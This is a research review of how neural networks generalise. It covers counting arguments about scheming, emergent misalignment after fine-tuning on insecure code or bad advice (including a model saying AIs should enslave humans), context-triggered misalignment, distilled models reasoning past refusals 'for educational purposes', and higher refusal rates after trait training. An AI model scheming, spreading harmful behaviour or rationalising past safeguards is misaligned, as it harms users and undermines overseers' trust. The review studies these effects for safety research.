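Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits to encode each example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. The shortcut gives the shorter total description below 9,000 examples, and the complex rule gives the shorter one above that. But if both rules fit the data perfectly, neither needs extra bits, and more data from the same distribution will never make the learner switch to the complex rule.

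Marty and colleagues tested this with pictures containing a digit, a colour and a watermark, and reported that networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. More data can also do harm by making a complicated, unreliable cue, such as a set of watermarks, worth learning.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. A survey passage in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn effects involving few inputs before those involving many. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to text, where a model might predict the same words from a memorised phrase, a sentence template or the topic. Its method briefly trains a small model to find the examples it learns slowly, then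 repeats or rephrases those examples in the larger model's training data. This can help only if some examples lack the easy feature, so it would not help in the two-feature example, where every example has it.

### Solutions that occupy more of weight space

Another explanation is that far more weight settings may produce one solution than another, so even a random search would find the first more often. Researchers call the amount of weight space a solution occupies its volume.

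Another way to choose the weights in the example with features 3y and y is to draw both at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only pairs that fit almost perfectly. The average of these pairs is close to (0.3, 0.1), the solution that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. But the pairs vary widely, and about a third of them follow the smaller feature when the larger one is reversed, which the gradient-descent solution never does.

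Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, link volume to simplicity. Let p(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and let K(f) be the approximate length of the shortest description of f. Their argument uses the bound

p(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the type of network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum probability. A function that always outputs 0 has a short description and can have a high probability. A function with no pattern needs a long list of outputs, so its probability must be tiny.

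Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions were simple. The bound alone would not have guaranteed this, since it sets only a maximum. They acknowledge that it describes what form a bias would take but does not prove that one exists.

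In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training finds solutions in proportion to their volume. They trained networks many thousands of times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and recorded how each one labelled the same 100 test pictures. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 pictures, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the trained networks. The researchers could not randomly sample real networks directly at this scale, so they estimated the result with a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The same labellings dominated in this estimate, and a labelling's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under random sampling. The average error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling.

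With less data, gradient descent clearly does better than random sampling. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. In their basic network, a typical weight setting that fit 30 training digits perfectly had 28.5% test accuracy, compared with 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank with more data in most, but not all, of their comparisons. They conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data is scarce and the network's design matters more as data grows. This would help explain the close match in the odd-or-even experiment, which used 10,000 training pictures.

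Volume also depends on the dataset. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on all 60,000 digits in a standard collection and on 1% of them. The network trained on all the digits also fit the small subset and classified new digits much better, but training on the subset alone never produced it. They estimated how far each network's weights could change before its loss on the subset rose too much. The region of weights within that limit was much smaller for the better network.

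On two other tasks, including modular arithmetic, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than other available solutions. This does not rule out the volume explanation, because many small regions can together have a large volume.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. The chance was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This chance shrank as training went on, as they expected for a model whose behaviour becomes more complex.

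Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network to fit its training data but do badly on other images, and it had less volume than an ordinary network. These results are consistent with the volume explanation, but the language-model experiment did not compare different solutions to the same data. Scherlis and Belrose consider the strongest version of the explanation, that training samples solutions exactly in proportion to volume and fit, "likely false" for real networks.

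Most of this work measures accuracy on test data from the training distribution. A solution's volume can predict its error on such data without predicting whether it will recognise a cow in an unfamiliar setting, such as a beach.

### What the model learned first

When a model learns a feature early, its error falls, and only the remaining error drives further learning. If the first feature fits every example, no error is left to make the model learn the others. This is why the fourth model in the table does not use the larger feature, and it may also explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments did not use complex features they were able to learn. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest feature first even when the data arrive in random order, so the simplicity and timing explanations partly overlap.

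The order of the training data can also matter. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned a simple rule and its exceptions. At the final test, 22.2% of people trained from simple to complex still used only the rule, compared with 30.2% of those trained in no set order and 56.9% of those trained from complex to simple. Learning the rule first seems to have made the exceptions easier to add. But the rule gave wrong answers for the exceptions, so people still had errors to learn from. The experiment does not show what happens when two rules both fit all the training data.

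Language models have usually learned a great deal before fine-tuning begins. This earlier training can make a feature easier to use. Wen and colleagues propose that mechanisms compete for a model's limited weights, and earlier training may also affect which ones win. D'Amour and colleagues showed in experiments with BERT that pretraining can leave such effects, but did not identify which part of pretraining caused them.

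### Why counting solutions is not enough

Some arguments about AI risk rely on counting the possible solutions. One concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well, whereas a non-schemer must have one of a narrower set of motives. According to this argument, if most of the solutions that fit the training data are schemers, training will probably produce one.

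The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed this argument in a report on scheming but relied mainly on a looser version. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In the network with seven yes-or-no inputs, for example, training on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the remaining combinations. Trained networks do much better when the correct function is simple.

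The count is only part of the calculation. If p(f) is now the probability that training produces solution f, the chance of getting a solution of kind X is

(sum of p(f) over fitting solutions of kind X) ÷ (sum of p(f) over all fitting solutions).

The probability that training produces a solution of kind X equals the share of solutions that are of kind X only if training is equally likely to reach every solution. Suppose a million solutions are of kind X and one is not, but training is ten million times as likely to reach that one as any particular solution of kind X. Training will then reach that one ten times out of eleven. Even if most solutions that fit the training data are of kind X, we can't conclude that training will probably produce one without knowing how likely it is to reach each solution.

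Complex functions can outnumber simple ones by enough to outweigh a strong bias towards simplicity. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of this bias by changing the spread of a network's starting weights. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With a small spread, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions rose with complexity, so simple and complex functions had similar total probabilities. With a large spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that training usually ended on one more complex than the correct function, and the network did worse on simple tasks.

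A defender of the counting argument can also reply that engineers spent decades finding methods to avoid overfitting, and that nobody has done the same for scheming. This reply has some merit, since poorly chosen starting weights do make networks generalise worse. But networks often generalise well even without the usual techniques against overfitting, so those techniques don't fully explain why networks generalise.

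The comparison with overfitting refutes the assumption that all solutions are equally likely, but it does not show that scheming is unlikely, because none of these experiments measured how likely training is to produce a schemer. Both sides of the dispute need an estimate of that probability, which they cannot get by counting solutions.

### Different procedures with the same behaviour

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues studied networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. They found two procedures for doing this, and small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could determine which one a network learned from the same data.

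Both procedures place the numbers around a circle. With p numbers in total, the number a sits at the angle θa = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number. The "clock" procedure adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(θa + θb − θc),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The "pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The line therefore identifies the sum, much as a slice identifies a part of a pizza. The scores come to

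|cos((θa − θb)/2)| × cos(θa + θb − θc).

The extra factor depends on the two inputs but not on c, so the correct answer still gets the highest score unless the factor is zero. The factor is zero when the inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre. When the inputs are nearly opposite, the scores are small, but a network can compensate by combining several circles with different values of k.

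Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. If a clock network and a pizza network answer all of them correctly, their answers never differ, although their confidence may. The weights (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 1) also give identical answers in training, but reversing the larger feature makes them disagree.

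## Whether a narrow lesson stays narrow

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on thousands of medical questions, each paired with a harmful answer. The examples fit the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" equally well. None of them concerns cars or money, so the training loss is the same whether or not the model still gives good advice on those subjects. The data do not determine how widely the model will apply what it learned.

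In practice, models often learn something closer to the broad rule. When the examples are harmful, the result is emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues found that it varies from one checkpoint to the next.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied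 that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans.

How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions the same team had fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not show it on the original tests either.

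Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

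Wang and colleagues also used RL to reward another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers in four subjects. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward is a single number and provides much less information than a written answer. They suggest that training may draw on a representation of bad behaviour that the model already has. Soligo and colleagues offer a related explanation: becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one subject, and the result is more stable (summarised by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*). If so, the inductive bias of fine-tuning favours the broad rule.

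### A change of character, or similarity to the training data

Many researchers explain the effect as a change of persona, meaning that the model starts to answer as a malicious character would. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a similar set of patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In the same study, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the effect. This would be expected if breadth depends on the data, because a rule about one subject doesn't fit bad examples from several.

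*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the idea of a complete change of character. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was close to zero in models without fine-tuning. The reported figure somewhat overstates the relation because it comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, but the relation held across many layers.

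They also changed the format of training data but not its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The patterns linked to misalignment also differed greatly between models trained on advice and models trained on code, which is hard to explain if every dataset activates the same evil character. A weaker version of the persona explanation can still be right, since a harmful persona could become active mainly on inputs that resemble the training data.

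The effect is also less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Three others showed the effect with only one seed. But Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion weights, so large size is not strictly required.

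### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) studied the relation between how strongly a model learns a behaviour in one subject and how often it shows that behaviour in other subjects. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5, and one each of Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer.

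Researchers trained models to show an unsafe persona, using dangerous answers about medicine or extreme sports. One answer told a methamphetamine user that withdrawal symptoms are often mild and need no professional support. The researchers tested each model on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social problems. They trained other models to show a sycophantic persona, using legal or medical answers that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs, and also tested these models on finance, security and sports. Another language model judged what share of the answers in each subject showed the persona.

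For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, as Miller and colleagues had found for accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject).

Here β is the slope of the line and α is its height. One line fitted all five models reasonably well. In the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, it accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9).

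Predictions for a new model were less accurate. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, the prediction was worse than using the new model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. OLMo 3 was one exception, with a slope from extreme sports to medicine of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

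To see how a prediction works, take a slope of 0.6, which is close to what Mukherjee and colleagues found between medicine and home repairs. Suppose that one fine-tuned model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 30% of home-repair questions. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, α equals Φ⁻¹(0.3), or −0.52. If a second model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and its predicted rate on home repairs is

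Φ(−0.52 + 0.6 × 1.28) ≈ Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%.

Given the typical error, the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%.

The judge counted any dangerous advice as unsafe, whether or not it was malicious. It classified 25.4% of the medical and home-repair answers as unsafe, while a stricter test based on Betley and colleagues' instructions classified 4.3% of the same answers as misaligned. The straight-line relation held under both tests. But much of what spread from one subject to another in these experiments was bad advice, not a wish to enslave humans.

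### Changing the amount of learning or the slope

Most training settings changed a model's position on the line but not the line itself. A lower learning rate or shorter training reduced unsafe answers in other subjects mainly because the model learned less in the training subject. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and low-rank training, which restricts weight changes to a small number of directions, had little effect on the slope. In the larger Qwen model, neither changed any slope by more than 0.13.

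The two-feature example suggests a reason. When gradient descent started from zero, the weights stayed in a 3 to 1 ratio at every step, so stopping early would leave both weights smaller without changing which feature the model relies on more. Similarly, settings that limit how much a model changes need not affect whether it learns the narrow or the broad rule.

Restricting training to some of the layers did change the slope. These models had between 28 and 64 layers, which process text one after another. For unsafe answers, updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope than updating only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three.

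A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. The table continues the worked example, on the assumption that both lines pass through the same point, 50% on medicine and 30% on home repairs.

| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe home-repair answers, slope 0.6 | Unsafe home-repair answers, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 48% |

Training runs can also differ in how often the models give unsafe answers in the training subject, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which this rate was nearly equal. Across all pairs, updating the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points. The median reduction was 28 points among pairs whose models gave unsafe answers to at least half the questions in the training subject.

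The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing the subject doesn't effectively make the inputs new for this behaviour. This may be partly because, in the examples they give, a user states a mistaken belief and the model agrees. A model can learn to respond to that pattern whatever the subject.

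Training only the last layers may also limit useful learning. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, updating later layers again gave lower slopes, this time for accuracy on other kinds of text and in other languages. They do not know why depth matters. Adding an "unsafe" pattern to the model's internal activity had the most effect in the middle layers, and its slopes did not fall steadily with depth.

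### Whether good behaviour spreads too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training on good behaviour has similarly broad effects. They had a language model write conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. They then trained a model with RL, using these conversations for 5% of the data and ordinary RL data for the rest. This model did better on 44 of 53 separately developed evaluations than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

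In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its 3.7-point improvement on a test of general misalignment could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations from all fields, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding the traits improved its results on seven of the ten.

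Part of the gain came from caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. But it also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. The behaviour may have spread less than the change of subject suggests, because rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty about a medical study also rewards honesty, which many of the evaluations measure.

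Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had no RL training. RL in general could therefore have caused the smaller drop, whether or not it rewarded good traits.

### Limiting the spread during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to stop harmful behaviour from spreading while a model trains. A remedy that simply prevents learning would be of little use to developers, so they also measured whether the model still learned the behaviour in its training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, using these remedies among others:

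- A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the original model.
- An activity penalty does the same for the model's internal activity.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" pattern to the internal activity during training, so that the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data. The researchers remove the pattern afterwards.
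- Data mixing adds ordinary, helpful answers on many subjects, equal to 5% of the original data. The researchers chose them at random or selected answers that deliberately misaligned models found much less probable than an aligned model did. They removed refusals from the selected answers.

The table averages the results over the four datasets, in per cent.

| Remedy | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the training subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
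|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Activity penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Mixing, random answers | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Mixing, selected answers | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Mixing in selected answers almost stopped the spread without reducing what the model learned in the training subject. In the two-feature example, one extra input where the features conflicted was enough to determine the weights. A good answer to a general question works similarly, because it fits "give bad medical advice" but not "give bad advice". These figures come from single training runs, so small differences between remedies mean little.

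Each remedy has a drawback. With the KL penalty, the model could not learn algebra problems in which symbols such as + and − had swapped meanings. It scored 0% to 1% on the harder levels, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Preventive steering worked badly with RL. A smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary RL, but fell to 38% when the researchers added the evil pattern at the strength they had used for fine-tuning. To select data, developers must train several misaligned models and use them to score every candidate answer, although they need to do this only once.

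Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early. In their emergent misalignment runs, at the last checkpoint before misalignment rose significantly, models had already acquired an average of 93% of their skill at writing insecure code. This is hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and colleagues' line, on which a model that has nearly finished learning should already show most of the spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules and found no strong examples of better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss. The studies used different data and measures, and a test can miss a small rise in misalignment. Early stopping may therefore work for some datasets, but developers would have to test for spread at each checkpoint.

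### Spread that ordinary tests miss

Data mixing can also leave harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate was still 22.3%.

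In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes ruled out the rule "always cause harm", but all the training examples fit the rule "cause harm when fish or the sea comes up". This second rule is narrower than general misalignment but much broader than poisoning fish recipes.

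Good examples that come after the bad ones can have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues found that, after training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment they measured. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly quick recoveries but attributes them largely to a difference in response length. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, but their models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

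## Correct answers from different teachers

Harmful or wrong answers can make a fine-tuned model misbehave, but the choice of teacher can also matter, even when every answer passes the same check.

### Three teachers and one student

*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (Tian, Ji et al., 2025) compared three teachers on the same 1.89 million queries: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and AM-Thinking-v1, a smaller reasoning model built by the researchers' own team at the property company Beike. Each teacher kept answering each query until a response scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic check. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on each teacher's responses, using the same training settings.

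They tested the three students on two years of AIME, a competition mathematics exam with 30 questions a year; MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The table gives their scores in per cent, along with the teachers' own scores on the 2025 AIME, which Ji, Tian and colleagues reported in *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025).

| Teacher | Teacher, AIME 2025 | Student, AIME 2025 | Student, AIME 2024 | Student, MATH500 | Student, LiveCodeBench |
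|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 98.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.5 | 62.2 | 79.4 | 93.9 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 70.9 | 95.8 | 57.0 |

Qwen3-235B-A22B, the strongest teacher, beat AM-Thinking-v1 by 7 points on the 2025 exam, but its student scored 10 points lower than AM-Thinking-v1's student.

The three sets of responses differed in length and predictability. Responses averaged 3,757 tokens for AM-Thinking-v1, 3,785 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4,197 for Qwen3. On maths questions, AM-Thinking-v1 wrote many very short responses and many very long ones, while most of DeepSeek-R1's were between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Researchers measure predictability by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. Under a separate language model, average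 perplexity was 2.5 for AM-Thinking-v1, 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.0 for Qwen3.

Tian and colleagues suggest that the wide range of lengths helped AM-Thinking-v1's student match its effort to a problem's difficulty. The maths results fit this explanation, since the student's average response was 5.2 times as long on AIME 2025 as on MATH500, compared with 3.7 times for DeepSeek-R1's student and 2.6 times for Qwen3's. The programming results fit less well, because DeepSeek-R1's student had the largest increase of the three, from 3,613 tokens per MATH500 problem to 30,731 per LiveCodeBench task, but got the lowest programming score.

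### Possible reasons for the gap

Ji and colleagues built AM-Thinking-v1 from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model that Tian and colleagues used for the students. This could make its responses easier to learn, because a student may need only a small change of weights to reproduce text from a model that started from the same weights. The scores on AIME 2025 are consistent with this explanation. The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's responses came within 2.2 points of its teacher, while the other two students finished 17 and 19 points below theirs. Other experiments have found that a shared starting point also matters when a student picks up traits from text unrelated to them. Fine-tuning a model from another family on the same three datasets would test the explanation, but Tian and colleagues used only one base model.

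The low perplexity is inconclusive because predictability, length, filtering and the shared base model all vary together with the teacher. When Ji and colleagues prepared the training data for AM-Thinking-v1, they discarded responses with high perplexity under one of their earlier models, which may have made the teacher's own writing more predictable. Tian and colleagues then filtered all three datasets by perplexity, with a different cut-off for each teacher.

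The check also didn't require a fully correct answer. The datasets are outcome-equivalent only in the sense that every response cleared the same score threshold. For general conversation, which made up 41.8% of the examples, a reward model scored each response for coherence, correctness and helpfulness. For code, the score was the share of up to ten tests that a program passed, so passing nine out of ten was enough.

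The benchmarks also do not show how the students behave out of distribution. Maths made up 29.5% of the training examples and code 17.1%, so the tests mostly contain new, and often harder, problems in familiar subjects. The students scored differently even on the easier maths problems. The experiment shows that students can learn different amounts from equally well-checked datasets, but not that models that look the same in training can then diverge.

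Tian and colleagues report one training run per teacher, and a ten-point difference on AIME is only three questions. They sampled 64 answers to each question, which reduces chance variation in the answers but not in the training. The student of AM-Thinking-v1 led on all four tests, so its lead is unlikely to be due to luck. The order of the other two students is less certain because it reverses on MATH500.

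Changing the teacher may also matter much less in other settings. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 maths questions, once with correct responses from Qwen3-32B and once with responses from DeepSeek-R1. The students' scores differed only modestly. The shared-weights explanation would predict this, because neither teacher was trained from the student's base model, but the study also used far less data than Tian and colleagues did.

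### Habits of exploration and checking

Student models can inherit a teacher's way of solving problems as well as its answers. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by studying the steps inside reasoning traces. In one task, the Game of 24, a model must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models all found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the answer and stopped, Grok 3 Mini Beta checked the answer before stopping, and DeepSeek-R1 tried several other combinations and backtracked along the way.

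Their method turns each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a list of the model's moves around it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, builds the tree and labels each move as a calculation, a check of earlier work, or a return to an earlier point to try something else. The similarity of two trees is

1 − (insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other) ÷ (size of the larger tree).

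For the moves, the researchers record how often each type follows every other type, and compare these frequencies between models. In both cases, a score of 1 means identical.

Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on responses from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how similar each model was to the teacher.

| Comparison with DeepSeek-R1 | Before distillation | After distillation |
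|---|---|---|
| Moves, MATH500 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Moves, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 |
| Trees, MATH500 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Trees, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 |

The student explored more possibilities and checked and backtracked more than before, but its individual attempts at a solution were no more likely to be right. The researchers also put example traces from DeepSeek-R1 into two other models' prompts, without any training. As the number of traces rose from zero to three, the models' moves on MATH500 became more like DeepSeek-R1's, but their trees showed no clear trend. Habits such as checking therefore seem easier to pass on than ways of dividing up a problem.

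The study had only one teacher, so it can't show that the student learned habits particular to DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models generally explore and check more than ordinary language models, so a student of any of them might have moved closer to DeepSeek-R1. The small change in the MATH500 trees is also hard to interpret, because human reviewers judged only about 80% of the extracted MATH500 representations correct.

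Ren and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using two datasets with the same questions, worked solutions and final answers. Only one dataset also included Qwen3-32B's long reasoning traces before the solutions. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B on each dataset, then gave both copies and the original model 300 harmful requests. The original model gave fully harmful responses to 20.0% of the requests, the model trained without traces to 23.3%, and the model trained with traces to 53.7%.

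All the training questions were about maths, so the traces did not cover harmful requests. But when given one, the model trained on the traces often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request could be "for educational purposes" and answered it. A keyword-based detector found this sort of reasoning in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% for the model trained without traces and 6.3% for the original model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces strengthen a general habit of looking for ways around obstacles, and that the model then treats refusal as another obstacle. The dataset with traces also contained much more text, so part of the effect could come from the amount of training on long responses.

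### Better answers with less reliable steps

A student can adopt a teacher's style of reasoning without the knowledge needed to use it well. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's worked solutions to questions from US medical licensing exams. They sampled 64 answers to each of 1,273 new questions and took the most common option. Accuracy rose from 74.7% before fine-tuning to 84.4% afterward, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

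The researchers also had another language model check the reasoning for factual errors. It was given the question, the answer key and one step at a time, and told to ignore tone and confidence. Excluding steps it was uncertain about, the student's error rate rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after. The teacher's own rate was 17.3%, so copying the teacher's errors doesn't explain the rise. Newly solved hard questions don't explain it either, because the rate also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, where the reasoning led to the correct option both before and after distillation.

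Accuracy could improve because choosing an option is much easier than justifying it. The majority vote went from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the original model's second most common answer, so a moderate shift in votes was enough. The reasoning contains many claims that grading the final letter doesn't check, such as why a patient cannot have some other disease, so a response can include a false claim of this kind and still end with the right option.

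Jiang and colleagues propose that the student learned to write like an expert without being able to support each claim. The error rate rose most, from 31.1% to 61.8%, in steps that suggest or weigh possible diagnoses. They also trained a student on solutions from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. This student was less accurate than the first, at 78.8%, but its reasoning was better, with an error rate that rose only to 41.1%.

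The error rate rose by 7.7 to 19.8 percentage points, depending on the judge and instructions. A clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model wrote each one, and found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The error rate rose less for larger students, such as Qwen3-32B, where it went from 22.8% to 30.6%.

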